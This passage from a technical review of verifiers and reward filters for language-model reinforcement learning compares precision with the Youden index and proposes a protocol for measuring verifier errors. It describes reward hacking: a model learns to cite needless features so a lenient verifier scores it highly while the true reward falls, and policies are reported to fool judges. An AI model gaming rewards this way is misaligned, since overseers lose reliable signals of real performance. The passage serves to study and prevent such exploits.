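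The result does not transfer directly to vetoes and penalties on single outputs. Liao and colleagues use the check only to choose the provisional key, so a correct solution that fails it still earns full reward if its answer wins the vote. A vote can't protect an essay or an unusual GPU kernel in this way, because no other outputs match it. The closest equivalent for such work would be a small deduction for a suspicious output, but exploits could still yield a net gain in reward.

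### Precision or the Youden index

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved conflict in the advice to developers, some of whom are told to favour a verifier's precision and others to maximise J. "Precision" here means the share of accepted outputs that are correct, as in verifier papers, so raising it requires a stricter verifier, whereas raising filter precision requires a more lenient filter.

The case for precision is that accepting wrong outputs is more dangerous than rejecting good ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that each kind of wrong output a verifier accepts lets the policy earn reward without solving the task. A policy can search for such outputs, whereas a wrongful rejection usually gives it nothing to exploit.

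Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a reward they could calculate exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether it cited the features that determined the decision. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Extra features never lowered its score, so the model learned to cite about eight when three would do. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to an average of 0.871.

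A verifier's selection error is the chance that it prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counted as half. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this equals (1 − J) / 2, so it gives the same information as J. In the main experiment, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that scored too harshly, a difference that J alone would not show. Generous verifiers also did more damage in the repeat runs, but the size of the effect was too uncertain to confirm.

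J is the share of correct outputs a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. It can be more useful than precision, which ignores the good work a verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 1% of correct outputs and no wrong ones has perfect precision, but its J is only 0.01, and the policy would learn very little. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse.

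A verifier's precision depends on how many outputs are correct, just as a filter's precision depends on how common exploits are, while J depends on neither. This helps explain the result of Liao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi present as part of the conflict. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for the check imply a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so it still carried useful information. Its precision was low mainly because few solutions were correct.

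Pushing for precision can make a filter reject more correct work or reduce the number of tasks a model solves. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge programs and subtracted 0.5 from its reward whenever it accepted a wrong one. On hard problems, precision rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 23% to 37%. With those figures, J increased only if more than about two-thirds of the programs were correct. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), adding a reward for verification to a reward for correct code raised precision from 28.5% to 38.4% and the share of tasks solved from 39.6% to 40.7%. Giving correctness less weight raised precision further, to 43.2%, but reduced the share of tasks solved to 38.9%.

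Gupta and Joshi attribute the advice to favour precision to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), but the current version of that paper says its results establish no general preference. Its test of unequal error rates could not separate the effects of the two kinds of error. For each group of programs, the training code randomly flipped all or none of the passed test results and, independently, all or none of the failed ones. Flipping only one kind made every result the same, so the policy learned nothing from that group. With a 40% chance of flipping passes and a 10% chance of flipping failures, 54% of groups would keep their advantages, 4% would have them reversed and 42% would lose them. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

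Plesner and colleagues also trained policies with two language-model judges. Both accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision, and the policy trained with it did much worse. The lower precision may have contributed to the worse policy, but it could also be partly a result of it, because a worse policy produces fewer correct outputs, which lowers the judge's precision.

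By contrast, Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which randomly rejecting correct work did more harm than randomly accepting incorrect work.

The break-even rule helps to reconcile the two positions. The filter setting with the highest J is best when ha equals (1 − h)b. If exploits make up 2% of rollouts, this requires each exploit to do 49 times as much harm as a lost genuine output. If exploits do less harm than that, the setting with the highest J rejects too much. An exploit that can spread through the policy may do more harm, which would justify a stricter filter. J is therefore a reasonable guide when mistakes are random and the developer has no better estimate of the harms, but known exploits deserve extra weight.

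It also matters which verdicts training uses. NOPO learns only from rejections, so those rejections must be correct. Xu and colleagues found that a language model checking its own answers caught 9% to 13% of the wrong ones but rejected few correct ones. Rewarding the answers it accepted would therefore work poorly, but its rejections could still be useful.

### How to measure the cost

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of imperfect verifiers. Its main items are:

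| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version and settings, with the evaluation grader listed separately |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J with its uncertainty, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; deliberate attacks on model judges |
| Training | True reward beside training reward, final and best versions of the policy, several seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, results by category |
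| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy of the rewards as well as the provisional answers |
| Data | Checked answer keys, published verdicts and code |

The runs with random rewards show how much a model improves without any useful reward signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without such runs, a filter could look harmless on that model even if it destroyed most of the useful signal.

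Measuring a filter's error rates requires a sample of accepted rollouts as well as rejected ones. Suppose a filter rejects 300 of 1,000 rollouts. A reviewer reads 100 of the rejected rollouts and finds that 10 are genuine, then reads 100 of the accepted rollouts and finds that 95 are genuine. Scaled to all 1,000 rollouts, this gives an estimated 30 genuine rollouts rejected and 665 accepted, so the wrongful rejection rate is 30 out of 695, or 4.3%. Because the reviewer read only 100 rejected rollouts, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 7%.

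In mathematics, a developer can get some labels without a reviewer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites each answer key in ways guaranteed to preserve its meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. The method is exact and takes little effort, but it tests forms the researcher thought of, which may differ from those the policy writes.

Developers need to repeat the measurement because both error rates can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, a difference that an average across all problems would hide. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong answers from a stronger model passed 19 reward models more often at a fixed threshold. The difference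 disappeared when the researchers reset the threshold to accept the same share of correct answers from each model, so adjusting the filter's threshold may sometimes be enough, without replacing the filter.

Training reward cannot show whether a filter helped, because the filter changes the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a reward that gave partial credit and a bonus for good formatting peaked at 0.358, while a reward for exact answers peaked at 0.216. But the first reward produced a slightly lower best rate of exact answers during training, 20.5% compared with 21.6%. The judge that stands in for the true reward can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that agreement with a stronger judge does not prove that an answer is correct, and Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to fool the stronger judge as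 well.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes three measures of a verifier: its agreement with a fixed reference, the quality of the policy after training, and its behaviour on outputs built to fool it. A filter can do well on one and badly on another.

To find what wrongful rejections cost the final policy, a developer can compare four runs:

| Run | Loophole | Filter |
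|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Off |
| 2 | Open | On |
| 3 | Closed | Off |
| 4 | Closed | On |

Wong and colleagues used the third run as their exploit-free baseline. The gap between the second and third runs combines the harm from missed exploits with the harm from wrongful rejections. The fourth run helps to separate the two because the policy cannot use the loophole, so any loss compared with the third run must come mainly from the filter's effect on legitimate work. This comparison is possible only where the developer can close the loophole, but the developer could run it in a test environment before using the filter elsewhere.

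Each condition needs several seeds. Arunkumar and colleagues trained two policies on the same exact reward and got final scores of 0.838 and 0.905. That gap is about as large as the drop caused by the verifier that encouraged extra citations. With one run per condition, chance could hide a drop in score caused by a filter or produce one that the filter didn't cause.

Finally, someone should read a sample of the rejected outputs, drawn from many tasks. Mistakes tend to cluster by task, so 100 rejections from five tasks provide much less information than 100 from fifty. Zhang's 47.6% rate of real bugs came from 2,821 programs, but clustering widened its plausible range to between 36% and 61%. Reading the outputs also shows whether the good ones the filter rejected have something in common. If most share a method or format, the developer can repair the rule before the policy learns to avoid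 that method or format.
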